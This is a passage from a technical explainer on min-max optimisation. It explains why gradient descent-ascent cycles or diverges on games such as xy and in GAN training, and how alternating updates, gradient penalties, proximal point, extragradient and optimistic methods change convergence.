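# Min-max optimisation: why gradient methods cycle or diverge, and what the weak Minty condition restores

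## Min-max problems and the operator behind them

A min-max problem sets two players against each other over one function f(x, y). One player controls x and wants f to be low, while the other controls y and wants f to be high:

min over x, max over y, of f(x, y).

Here x and y may be single numbers or vectors with billions of entries. Mathematicians have studied such problems since John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Most of the classical theory treats functions that are convex in x (bowl-shaped) and concave in y (dome-shaped), but many problems in machine learning have neither shape. On those problems, the obvious method, in which each player follows its own gradient, can cycle forever or diverge, so theorists look for weaker conditions under which some modified gradient method converges. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020) proposed one such condition, the weak Minty condition,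 in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*.

Matching Pennies is an example. Two children each show a coin. The second child wins a penny if the faces match and loses one if they differ. Suppose the first child shows heads with probability (1 + x)/2 and the second with probability (1 + y)/2, so that x and y run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The second child's average winnings per round are xy, which the first child wants to minimise and the second wants to maximise.

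A generative adversarial network (GAN) has the same form. The variables x are the parameters of a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into images or sound. The variables y are the parameters of a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the generator's output from real samples, and f measures how well it does so. In adversarial training, x contains the parameters of a classifier, and y is a small disturbance of its inputs that raises its error. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) treats a version in which one disturbance y applies to every training example and the loss is in general neither convex in x nor concave in y.

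Developers still train generative models with adversarial losses, often as a finishing step. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys ways to turn a diffusion model, which builds an image over many steps, into one that needs only a few. Several of these methods train the faster model against a discriminator. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes an audio model trained by alternating generator and discriminator updates, with two further losses, so that the generator works in one step. Min-max problems also arise in aligning language models with people's preferences. These preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and then no single score can rank the answers. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study an approach that treats alignment to such preferences as a two-player game and looks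 for its equilibrium. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, optimal transport and distributionally robust optimisation (doing well on the worst of a range of plausible data distributions) among the applications of min-max optimisation.

### Gradient descent-ascent and the operator F

Write ∇x f for the vector of partial derivatives of f with respect to x, and ∇y f likewise. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) moves both players at the same time, one down and one up:

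x⁺ = x − η∇x f(x, y),  y⁺ = y + η∇y f(x, y).

The number η > 0 is the step size and the superscript ⁺ marks the next value. Stacking the variables into one vector z = (x, y) and flipping the sign of the second gradient gives the operator

F(z) = (∇x f(x, y), −∇y f(x, y)),

and GDA becomes z⁺ = z − ηF(z).

The sensible step size depends on how fast F changes. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number with ‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ for all z and w, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm. A step of length d changes F by at most Ld, so step sizes in this field are nearly always given as multiples of 1/L. For f = xy, L is 1. For f = x²y², no finite L exists on the whole plane, because F grows like the cube of the distance from the origin.

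The GDA update z − ηF(z) has the same form as gradient descent, but F is not the gradient of any function when the players interact. If F were the gradient of some function φ with the same constant L, every step with η below 2/L would lower φ until the gradient vanished, so a run could never return to an earlier point. The order of differentiation does not matter for φ, so differentiating the x-part of F by y would have to give the same result as differentiating the y-part by x. The first gives ∇²xy f and the second gives its negative (transposed, when x and y are vectors), so they agree only where ∇²xy f = 0. F is therefore a gradient only when f splits into g(x) + h(y), which means that neither player's choice affects the other's gradient. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example f = x² + y², for which F is the gradient of x² − y².

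The Jacobian of F, the matrix of its partial derivatives, makes this visible. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part in exactly one way, and for a min-max problem the two parts are

S = [ ∇²xx f, 0 ; 0, −∇²yy f ]  and  A = [ 0, ∇²xy f ; −∇²yx f, 0 ].

S contains each player's own curvature, and A contains the interaction. Near a point z* where F(z*) = 0, F(z) is approximately (S + A)u, where u = z − z*. If the players move continuously, with dz/dt = −F(z), half the squared distance to z* changes at a rate of approximately −uᵀ(S + A)u. This equals −uᵀSu, because A is antisymmetric and so uᵀAu = 0. Near z*, then, S changes the players' distance from z*, while A only moves them perpendicular to u.

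The function f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y² shows both effects. Its operator is F = (ax + by, ay − bx), and under the continuous motion the point rotates around the origin at angular speed b while its distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−at). With a = 0, as in Matching Pennies, the point only rotates. When f is convex in x and concave in y, S has no negative eigenvalues anywhere, and F is called monotone.

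The split holds for the Jacobian at each point separately. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one cannot in general write F itself as a pure gradient field plus a field whose Jacobian is antisymmetric everywhere.

The lack of a φ matters in practice as well as in proofs. Letcher and colleagues note that the losses of a GAN's generator and discriminator are poor indicators of image quality, so there is no single number to track during training. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, attribute two further problems to the lack of a φ. Gradient play in games can have periodic orbits, which gradient flows cannot, and it can settle at points where one player could still do better by moving alone.

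### Stationary points, saddle points and local minimax points

A stationary point is a z with F(z) = 0, where GDA stays put. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

A local saddle point satisfies this only for x near x* and y near y*.

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) argued that the local saddle point is the wrong target for most machine learning because it suits games in which both players move simultaneously. In GANs and adversarial training, as people usually formulate them, x moves first and y replies. The order doesn't affect the value when f is convex-concave on bounded sets, but it can for other functions. For example, f = sin(x + y) has no saddle point,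 even locally. Its min-max is 1 and its max-min is −1, because whoever moves second can always choose the value of f they prefer.

Their replacement, the local minimax point, accounts for the maximising player's reply to x. The point (x*, y*) is local minimax if y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·) and, for every small enough radius ε, x* is a local minimum of the function max f(x, y), where the maximum is over y within ε of y*. For differentiable f without constraints, every local saddle point is local minimax and every local minimax point is stationary. Neither converse holds, as small changes to one quadratic show.

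| f(x, y) | (0, 0) stationary | (0, 0) local minimax | (0, 0) saddle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² − y² | yes | yes | yes |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | yes | yes | no |
| −x² + xy − y² | yes | no | no |

In the second row, f = −x² when y is held at 0, so the first player can lower f by moving x either way, and the origin is not a saddle point. But the second player then replies with y = 5x/2, which raises f to 21x²/4, so the first player does better to stay at the origin. In the third row, the best reply is y = x/2, which raises f only to −3x²/4. The first player therefore gains by leaving the origin even after the reply, and the origin is just a stationary point.

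The second row also shows that these definitions match the behaviour of GDA only loosely. The Jacobian of F at the origin has eigenvalues ±i√21, so GDA with equal step sizes spirals away from this local minimax point. GDA converges to it if the ratio of y's step size to x's is fixed at any value above 1 and both step sizes are small enough. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as this ratio grows without limit, the points where GDA can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

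Local minimax points do not always exist, and a global minimax point need not be a local one. For example, when f = 0.2xy − cos y with y between −2π and 2π, the first player's best choice is x = 0, to which the best replies are y = π and y = −π. But the derivative in x at (0, π) is 0.2π, not zero. The worst case over y has a kink at x = 0, and a method that only looks for F(z) = 0 would miss this solution.

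### Constraints and the Stampacchia inequality

In Matching Pennies x and y cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1, and with limits like these F need not vanish at a solution. A player at the edge may have a nonzero gradient that points out of the permitted set. The Stampacchia variational inequality covers this case. For a closed convex set Z of permitted points, it asks for a z* in Z with

⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z,

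where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Every permitted move away from z* makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with F(z*), and since the players move along −F, no permitted direction offers a first-order gain. Without constraints one may choose z = z* − F(z*). The left side is then −‖F(z*)‖², and the inequality forces F(z*) = 0.

When each player has a separate set of permitted choices, the condition splits into one inequality per player. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Dual Extrapolation for Coherent Non-monotone Variational Inequalities*, therefore call a solution a first-order Nash equilibrium. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, use an approximate form, in which neither player has a permitted direction that improves f at a first-order rate above ε. They stress that this is a weak condition, since every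 local saddle point and local minimax point satisfies it. The Minty inequality is almost the same but evaluates F at z instead of z*, which makes it a stronger condition when F is continuous.

### What it means to converge

An algorithm produces a sequence z₁, z₂, …, z_T, and a theorem may concern any of several things one could extract from it.

- The last iterate is z_T itself.
- The average iterate is (z₁ + … + z_T)/T.
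- The best iterate is whichever of the T points scores best on some chosen yardstick.

A bound on the last iterate at every T is also a bound on the best iterate. The average is different because it may be a point the algorithm never visited. When players circle an equilibrium, the average of their positions can reach it even though they never do. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which bounded regret (a player's total shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) makes the averages converge while the iterates may cycle indefinitely.

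Averaging the iterates is guaranteed to work when f is convex in x and concave in y. Song and colleagues note that this guarantee is lost without that structure. For example, the midpoint between two good settings of a neural network need not be a good setting. In *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) note that the last iterates typically perform reasonably well for GANs in practice. Results for problems without convex-concave structure therefore mostly concern the last or the best iterate.

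The gap between those two can be large. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) studied the optimistic multiplicative weights update, a standard method for games in which the players choose probabilities, in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…*. On two-by-two games whose equilibrium mixes both actions, the error of the best iterate after T iterations is at most of order T^(−1/6). The error of an iterate drawn at random from the run is at least of order 1/log T in the worst case. The last iterate eventually converges in each game, but no single rate holds across all of them.

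Two yardsticks are common. The duality gap at (x, y) is

max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y),

which is the most the two players could gain in total by each moving alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. It has two drawbacks. On an unbounded domain it can be infinite, as it is for f = xy everywhere except at the origin, so Golowich and colleagues measure it only over balls around the solution. And without convex-concave structure, computing it means solving two global optimisation problems.

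The other measure is ‖F(z)‖, which equals the length of the full gradient of f, since flipping a sign does not change a length. It needs no extra computation, because the algorithm computes F(z) anyway. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, prefer it because nobody knows how to extend the gap properly to operators that are not monotone. Its drawback is that it is zero at every stationary point, including the useless one in the last row of the table. Many papers report ‖F(z)‖² instead, and a rate of 1/T for the square is only 1/√T for the length. Under constraints ‖F(z)‖ is unsuitable, since F may be far from zero at a solution. The usual substitute is the distance that one GDA step, projected back onto the permitted set, would move the point.

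## Cycling and divergence on the simplest game

On f(x, y) = xy, with x and y free to take any real value, GDA never gets closer to the solution, whatever the step size. The operator F(z) = (y, −x) vanishes only at the origin, which is the game's saddle point. GDA fails because of rotation, since the curvature part S of the Jacobian is zero and only the interaction part A remains. Non-convexity is not the cause, because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, which makes the game convex-concave.

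Suppose first that the players move continuously, with dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. Then

d(x² + y²)/dt = −2xy + 2xy = 0,

so the point travels on a circle around the origin and completes a lap every 2π units of time. In Matching Pennies terms, when the second child leans towards heads, the first drifts to tails to avoid a match. The second then follows to tails, the first swings back to heads, and the chase never ends.

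GDA replaces this curved path with short straight steps. One step gives

x⁺² + y⁺² = (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel. The step is perpendicular to the line from the origin, so it always ends outside the circle it started on. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the numbers are as follows.

| GDA steps | Squared distance from the solution | Distance | Laps | Distance of the average iterate |
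| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.70 | 1.64 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | 145 | 15.9 | 1.44 |

Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. If the step size changes over time, the squared distance after T steps is its starting value times the product of the factors 1 + η_t², which is never below 1. For η_t = 1/√t this product is T + 1, and for η_t = 1/t it levels off at about 3.7. Different step sizes for the two players don't help either, although they made GDA converge on −x² + 5xy − y². With steps η₁ for x and η₂ for y, the weighted distance x²/η₁ + y²/η₂ grows by the factor 1 + η₁η₂ at every step.

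With a fixed step size, the average eventually diverges too, as the last column shows. The average of the first T iterates is ‖z_T − z₀‖/(ηT) away from the solution at the origin, and ‖z_T‖ grows exponentially. But if T is chosen in advance and η = 1/√T, the iterates' distance from the solution grows by a factor of less than √e ≈ 1.65 over the whole run, so the average ends within 2.65/√T of the solution. The last iterate is still farther away than the starting point.

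### Taking turns

In practice, people often update the two networks of a GAN one after the other. Alternating GDA does the same, using the new value of x to update y.

x⁺ = x − ηy,  y⁺ = y + ηx⁺.

This small change stops the divergence, because the quantity E = x² − ηxy + y² never changes. To check this, start from its value after the step and use the two update rules in turn:

x⁺² − ηx⁺y⁺ + y⁺² = x⁺² + y⁺(y⁺ − ηx⁺) = x⁺² + y⁺y
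= x⁺² + (y + ηx⁺)y = x⁺(x⁺ + ηy) + y²
= x⁺x + y² = (x − ηy)x + y² = x² − ηxy + y².

For η below 2, the points with a given E form an ellipse around the origin. The iterates stay on this ellipse, so they neither converge nor diverge. Their squared distance from the origin lies between E/(1 + η/2) and E/(1 − η/2). Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance stays between 0.976 and 1.026, whereas simultaneous GDA reaches a distance of 145 after 1,000 steps.

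*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for games xᵀAy, where A is a payoff matrix. There the maximising player moves first, which flips the sign of the cross term. The iterates stay bounded if √(η₁η₂) is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The theorem also allows equality, but the ellipse then degenerates into two parallel lines and the iterates can grow without bound. On xy with η = 2, for example, alternating GDA goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and so on.

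They also showed that alternating GDA preserves volume. Each half-step is a shear, which slides points parallel to one set of axes, so a cloud of starting points changes shape but not volume. Simultaneous GDA on xy, by contrast, multiplies areas by 1 + η² per step. Henri Poincaré's 1890 theorem states that if a system preserves volume and all its orbits stay bounded, almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning that the system comes back arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. A recurrent system need not repeat exactly. For example, continuous-time GDA on x₁y₁ + √2·x₂y₂ consists of two circular motions with speeds 1 and √2. It keeps coming back arbitrarily close to its start but never returns there exactly, unless one of the two pairs begins at the origin.

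Because the iterates of alternating GDA stay bounded, their averages converge with a fixed step size. Summing the updates gives x_T − x₀ = −η(y₀ + … + y_{T−1}). The left side is bounded, so the average of y shrinks like 1/T, and the same argument works for x. The averages of simultaneous GDA shrink only like 1/√T, with a step size chosen based on T.

Limits on the players' choices complicate this, because projecting back onto the permitted set can change the energy E. The standard case is a matrix game, in which each player picks probabilities for a finite list of actions. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) follows alternating GDA on rock-paper-scissors. At first the players' strategies hit the edges of the permitted set, and the energy falls each time. Then they settle into a cycle that no longer touches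 the edges, and the energy stays constant.

Nan and colleagues proved that the averages converge at rate 1/T in any matrix game with an interior equilibrium, where both players use every action with positive probability. Their proof requires a step of at most the smallest of those probabilities divided by ‖A‖, about 0.19 for rock-paper-scissors. For other matrix games, they proved the same rate only when play starts close enough to an equilibrium. In tests on random games with up to 60 × 120 actions, with a step of 0.01 and a million iterations, the averages from alternating GDA improved at about 1/T, while simultaneous GDA did not converge.

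### How much curvature GDA needs

GDA does converge if the players have some curvature of their own. Near a stationary point, each eigenvalue a + ib of the Jacobian of F contributes a motion that GDA multiplies by 1 − η(a + ib) at every step. The squared size of this factor is

(1 − ηa)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²),

which is below 1 exactly when 0 < η < 2a/(a² + b²). On xy the eigenvalues are ±i, so a = 0 and no step qualifies. Mazumdar and colleagues note that a stationary point attracts nearby points under the continuous motion when all eigenvalues have positive real part. The bound shows how small the steps must be for GDA to inherit this. Rotation enters through b², so strong rotation forces small steps even where the continuous motion converges quickly.

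For f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + xy − (a/2)y², the Jacobian of the field (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) has eigenvalues a ± i everywhere, so the bound holds on the whole plane. The best step size is a/(a² + 1), which multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1/(a² + 1) at each iteration.

| Curvature a | GDA converges for η below | Best η | Steps to halve the distance at the best η |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
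| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.099 | about 140 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 | about 13,900 |
| 0 | never | none | never |

Without the interaction term, gradient descent on (a/2)x² converges for every step size below 2/a, which is 20 when a = 0.1. The interaction term cuts that limit by a factor of about 100.

The same calculation works for functions that are not quadratic. Call f strongly convex-concave with constant μ > 0 if it stays convex in x and concave in y after one subtracts (μ/2)‖x‖² and adds (μ/2)‖y‖². Then ⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ μ‖z − w‖² for all z and w. Since F(z*) = 0 at the solution,

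‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z)‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖z − z*‖².

GDA therefore converges from any starting point if η is below 2μ/L². At the best step, μ/L², the number of steps needed grows like (L/μ)², so GDA converges slowly when the curvature μ is small relative to L. Extragradient, covered in later sections, converges on xy without added curvature.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

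The circles on xy are one case of a broader result. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of learning rules known as follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and plays the mix of actions that maximises total earnings minus a penalty h. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient play, and an entropy penalty gives the multiplicative weights method. The theorem assumes

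- a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions and an interior equilibrium,
- continuous time,
- for each player, a penalty that is continuous, strictly convex and smooth away from the edges of the strategy set (and within each edge).

The two players may use different penalties. The conclusion is that almost every trajectory is recurrent.

As for alternating GDA, the proof combines volume preservation with a conserved quantity. Each player's totals change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's current play, so the motion preserves volume in the space of differences between totals. The conserved quantity is the sum over both players of h*(s) − ⟨s, p*⟩, where s is the player's vector of totals, p* is the player's equilibrium strategy and h*(s) is the largest value of ⟨s, p⟩ − h(p) over all strategies p. With h(p) = ‖p‖²/2 and no limits on p, this sum is half the squared distance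 from the equilibrium, up to a constant, which stays fixed on the circles of the game xy.

If there is no interior equilibrium and h satisfies a slightly stronger assumption, play instead drifts towards the actions used in some equilibrium and keeps moving among mixtures of them. It settles at a single point only when the game has a unique equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extended the recurrence result to networks of players in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game, provided the network game has an interior equilibrium.

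Each player's average regret still falls like 1/t, whatever the opponents do. But the recurrence theorem covers only continuous time, and on xy, simultaneous discrete steps diverge.

### Hidden bilinear games

In a GAN, each player controls the parameters of a neural network, but the payoff depends on the networks' outputs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, modelled this with "hidden bilinear games", in which a smooth nonlinear map takes each player's parameters to outputs that are used as strategies in a matrix game. The payoff is in general neither convex in one player's parameters nor concave in the other's.

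A small example is xy behind the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

f(x, y) = (σ(x) − ½)(σ(y) − ½).

For fixed y > 0, f is convex in x to the left of 0 and concave to the right. Under continuous gradient play, cosh x + cosh y stays constant, so the orbits are closed curves around the origin, as they are for xy. In discrete time, GDA moves away from the origin. F is perpendicular to the gradient of cosh x + cosh y, so each GDA step moves along a tangent to the current level curve of cosh x + cosh y. Since this function is strictly convex, each step increases its value.

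Flokas and colleagues proved results of this kind for a wide class of maps. In the two-action case, let p(θ) be the probability that the first player, with parameters θ, picks the first action, and define q(φ) in the same way for the second player. However many parameters there are, θ moves back and forth along a single path, the one that gradient ascent on p would follow from the same starting point. The value of p therefore determines θ, the same holds for q and φ, and the whole motion reduces to two numbers, p and q. A starting point is "safe" if neither player begins at a stationary point of their own map and both paths pass through the equilibrium probabilities. From every safe starting point, the orbit is periodic (or stays put, if it starts at the equilibrium), and the time averages of p and q converge to their equilibrium values. Because the maps are nonlinear, the average parameters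 need not give the equilibrium probabilities.

For more than two actions, they assumed that separate parameters control each action's probability, with Lagrange multipliers (extra variables) forcing the probabilities to sum to one. Motion from a safe start again conserves a quantity. With sigmoid maps the motion is recurrent, and in discrete time GDA never lowers that quantity.

From an unsafe start, GDA can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game. Suppose the first player's equilibrium probability is 0.5 but the path leads to a local peak of p at 0.3. The second player can then exploit the shortfall indefinitely. If q comes to rest at a value where the first player would gain from a higher p, both players stop there. Flokas and colleagues constructed nonlinear maps for which GDA ends at such spurious points from a set of starting points with positive volume,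 in both continuous and discrete time.

### The one-parameter GAN and real GANs

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) brought this rotation to many GAN researchers' attention with the following example. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator has one parameter x and always outputs x. The discriminator has one parameter y and gives each number u the score yu. Up to a constant, the GAN objective is g(xy) for an increasing function g, with g(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) for the original GAN loss and g(t) = t for the Wasserstein GAN, a later variant.

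The operator is g′(xy)·(y, −x), which points in the same direction as the operator for xy and differs only in length. The orbits are therefore the same circles, but the speed along them varies. Simultaneous GDA moves outwards at every step for any step size. When the generator's output reaches the data at 0, the discriminator is at its steepest, so the next update pushes the output past the target. In Mescheder and colleagues' experiments, alternating updates oscillated in stable cycles.

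One proposed remedy is a gradient penalty, which adds curvature by penalizing the discriminator for having a steep slope. In this example it subtracts (γ/2)y² from the objective. For g(t) = t, the Jacobian of F then has eigenvalues γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1). If γ is at most 2, GDA converges exactly when η is below γ. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears, and GDA with η = 1 reaches the solution in two steps from any start. From (3, 5), for example, it goes to (−2, −2) and then to (0, 0).

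Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalizing the discriminator's gradient at real samples (R1) or at generated samples (R2) makes training converge for general GANs if the steps are small enough. The theorem assumes that training starts close enough to the equilibrium, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and that some regularity conditions hold. With the R1 penalty they trained image models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas training without it soon collapsed to a few kinds of image.

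Researchers still test new methods on the one-parameter GAN. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty on the distance between the generator and a running average of its own past parameters. This damps the generator's circling, so it spirals in to the equilibrium instead.

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether GANs rotate like this in practice. They trained GANs on a mixture of two Gaussians and on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), then computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best parameters of each run. Many of these eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which indicates strong rotation. Most of the points were still stable, with positive real parts, so the players would spiral inwards rather than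 keep circling. On the Gaussian mixture, ordinary gradient descent gave unstable results, as expected when b is large compared with a and the step is too big.

Berard and colleagues also found that the generator never reached a minimum of its own loss. It stopped at a saddle point of that loss, held there by the discriminator's reactions, and still produced good samples. Similarly, GDA can reach the origin of −x² + 5xy − y², although the first player is at a maximum of its own loss there. However, they chose the end points for performance, so we can learn little from the measurements about runs that failed.

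GAN training can also diverge instead of cycling. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved that a newer "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated sample against a real one, has the same convergence problem without a penalty, and that R1 or R2 alone is enough for convergence near the equilibrium. But on a test set with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, training with R1 alone diverged early for both the classic and the relativistic loss, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this with the relativistic loss. The discriminator's gradients on generated samples exploded. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the players starting far from the equilibrium, where the local theorem does not apply. With R1 and R2 together, both losses trained stably. The relativistic loss covered all 1,000 kinds of image, and the classic loss covered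 693.

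## What convex-concave structure guarantees

GDA diverges on xy even though this function is convex-concave. Other gradient methods converge on every convex-concave function that has a saddle point and a finite Lipschitz constant L, from any starting point. Their proofs rely mainly on one property of F, monotonicity:

⟨F(z) − F(w), z − w⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and w.

For a function of one variable, this means that the function never decreases.

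A convex function lies above its tangents and a concave function lies below them. For two points z = (x, y) and w = (u, v), a convex-concave f therefore satisfies

⟨∇x f(x, y), x − u⟩ ≥ f(x, y) − f(u, y),
−⟨∇y f(x, y), y − v⟩ ≥ f(x, v) − f(x, y).

Adding the two lines gives what we can call the gap inequality:

⟨F(z), z − w⟩ ≥ f(x, v) − f(u, y).

Swapping z and w gives ⟨F(w), w − z⟩ ≥ f(u, y) − f(x, v). Adding the two inequalities cancels the right-hand sides and leaves monotonicity. The converse also holds. If z and w differ only in x, monotonicity reduces to convexity of f in x, and the same argument gives concavity in y. Some monotone operators do not come from any min-max problem. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that their proofs cover these too.

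Now let w be a solution z*, where F(z*) = 0. Monotonicity becomes

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z,

so the direction −F(z), in which the players move, never points away from a solution. Its angle with the line from z to z* is at most 90 degrees, and on xy it is exactly 90 degrees everywhere. Convex-concave structure also removes the useless stationary points. If F(z*) = 0, the gap inequality at z* gives f(x*, v) ≤ f(u, y*) for all u and v, which makes z* a saddle point. A small ‖F(z)‖ is therefore a more meaningful target here than in general.

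### Using the gradient from the next point

One GDA step changes the squared distance to z* by −2η⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ + η²‖F(z)‖². Monotonicity ensures that the first term is never positive, but it can be zero, and then the second term pushes the point outwards. The proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by using the gradient from the point where the step ends:

z⁺ = z − ηF(z⁺).

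Since z = z⁺ + ηF(z⁺), expanding the square gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z⁺), z⁺ − z*⟩ − η²‖F(z⁺)‖².

The last term now has a minus sign, so for any η > 0 the distance falls at every step until the method reaches a solution. On xy, the new point is the GDA point divided by 1 + η², and each step divides the squared distance by 1 + η².

The difficulty is that z⁺ appears on both sides of the update. When η is below 1/L, we can find it by repeated substitution, starting with w = z and replacing w by z − ηF(w) over and over. Each round multiplies the error by at most ηL. The first round is an ordinary GDA step. Stopping after the second round gives Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976:

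z̄ = z − ηF(z),  z⁺ = z − ηF(z̄).

The players take a trial step to z̄, then go back to z and move using the gradient they found at z̄. On xy, this multiplies z by the matrix I − ηA + η²A², where A is the matrix of F and A² = −I. The point shrinks by the factor 1 − η² and moves sideways by η times its distance from the origin, so the squared distance is multiplied by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

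Extragradient needs two gradients per step. Popov's optimistic gradient method of 1980 needs only one new gradient, because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial point to make the next trial step:

z̄ₖ = zₖ − ηF(z̄ₖ₋₁),  zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ηF(z̄ₖ).

The table below gives the factor by which each method multiplies the squared distance to the solution at each step on xy. For the optimistic gradient method, this is the average factor over a long run, since each step depends on the two points before it.

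| Step size η | GDA | Proximal point | Extragradient | Optimistic gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 3.73 |

Extragradient converges on xy for η below 1 and is fastest at η = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The optimistic gradient method converges only for η below 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, but near η = 0.5 it makes more progress per iteration than extragradient while computing half as many gradients.

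### Where extragradient needs monotonicity

For any point w, the two extragradient formulas give the identity

‖z⁺ − w‖² = ‖z − w‖² − 2η⟨F(z̄), z̄ − w⟩ − η²‖F(z)‖² + η²‖F(z) − F(z̄)‖².

Since z and z̄ are η‖F(z)‖ apart, the last term is at most η⁴L²‖F(z)‖², and so

‖z⁺ − w‖² ≤ ‖z − w‖² − 2η⟨F(z̄), z̄ − w⟩ − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖².

This holds for any F with Lipschitz constant L. We use monotonicity when we set w = z*, to ensure that ⟨F(z̄), z̄ − z*⟩ is not negative. With η = 1/(√2·L), each step then lowers the squared distance to z* by at least ‖F(z)‖²/(4L²). The total decrease cannot exceed D², where D is the distance from the starting point to z*, so at least one of the first T iterates satisfies ‖F(z)‖ ≤ 2LD/√T.

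Without monotonicity, the product can be negative and the distance can grow. For f = −x² + 5xy − y², whose local minimax point at the origin is not a saddle point, F(1, 0) = (−2, −5). The product with z − z* = (1, 0) is −2, so the players' direction points away from the solution. Extragradient still converges on this function if η is below 1/√21 ≈ 0.22. In the general proof, the term −η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖² can offset a product that is only slightly negative. The variant EG+ uses this offset by taking a long trial step and a short update.

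### The average and the last iterate

The same inequality gives a rate for the duality gap. Add it up over T steps for a fixed w = (u, v), with η at most 1/L. The squared distances cancel except for the first and the last, which leaves

⟨F(z̄₁), z̄₁ − w⟩ + … + ⟨F(z̄_T), z̄_T − w⟩ ≤ ‖z₀ − w‖²/(2η).

By the gap inequality, each product is at least f(x̄ₖ, v) − f(u, ȳₖ). Let (x̂, ŷ) be the average of the trial points. Since f is convex in x and concave in y,

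f(x̂, v) − f(u, ŷ) ≤ ‖z₀ − w‖²/(2ηT).

Taking the worst v and u in a ball around the solution gives a 1/T bound on the average iterate's duality gap over that ball. Arkadi Nemirovski proved this rate for bounded domains in 2004, and his earlier work implies that no method using only gradients can improve it by more than a constant factor. The proof uses convexity and concavity twice, in the gap inequality and in the averaging step.

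*Universal Extra-Gradient Method for Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (Chakraborty, Rodomanov and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy by the largest average of these products over all permitted w. This measure bounds the duality gap and is easier to compute because it is linear in w. The paper's extragradient method adjusts its step sizes automatically, without requiring the value of L.

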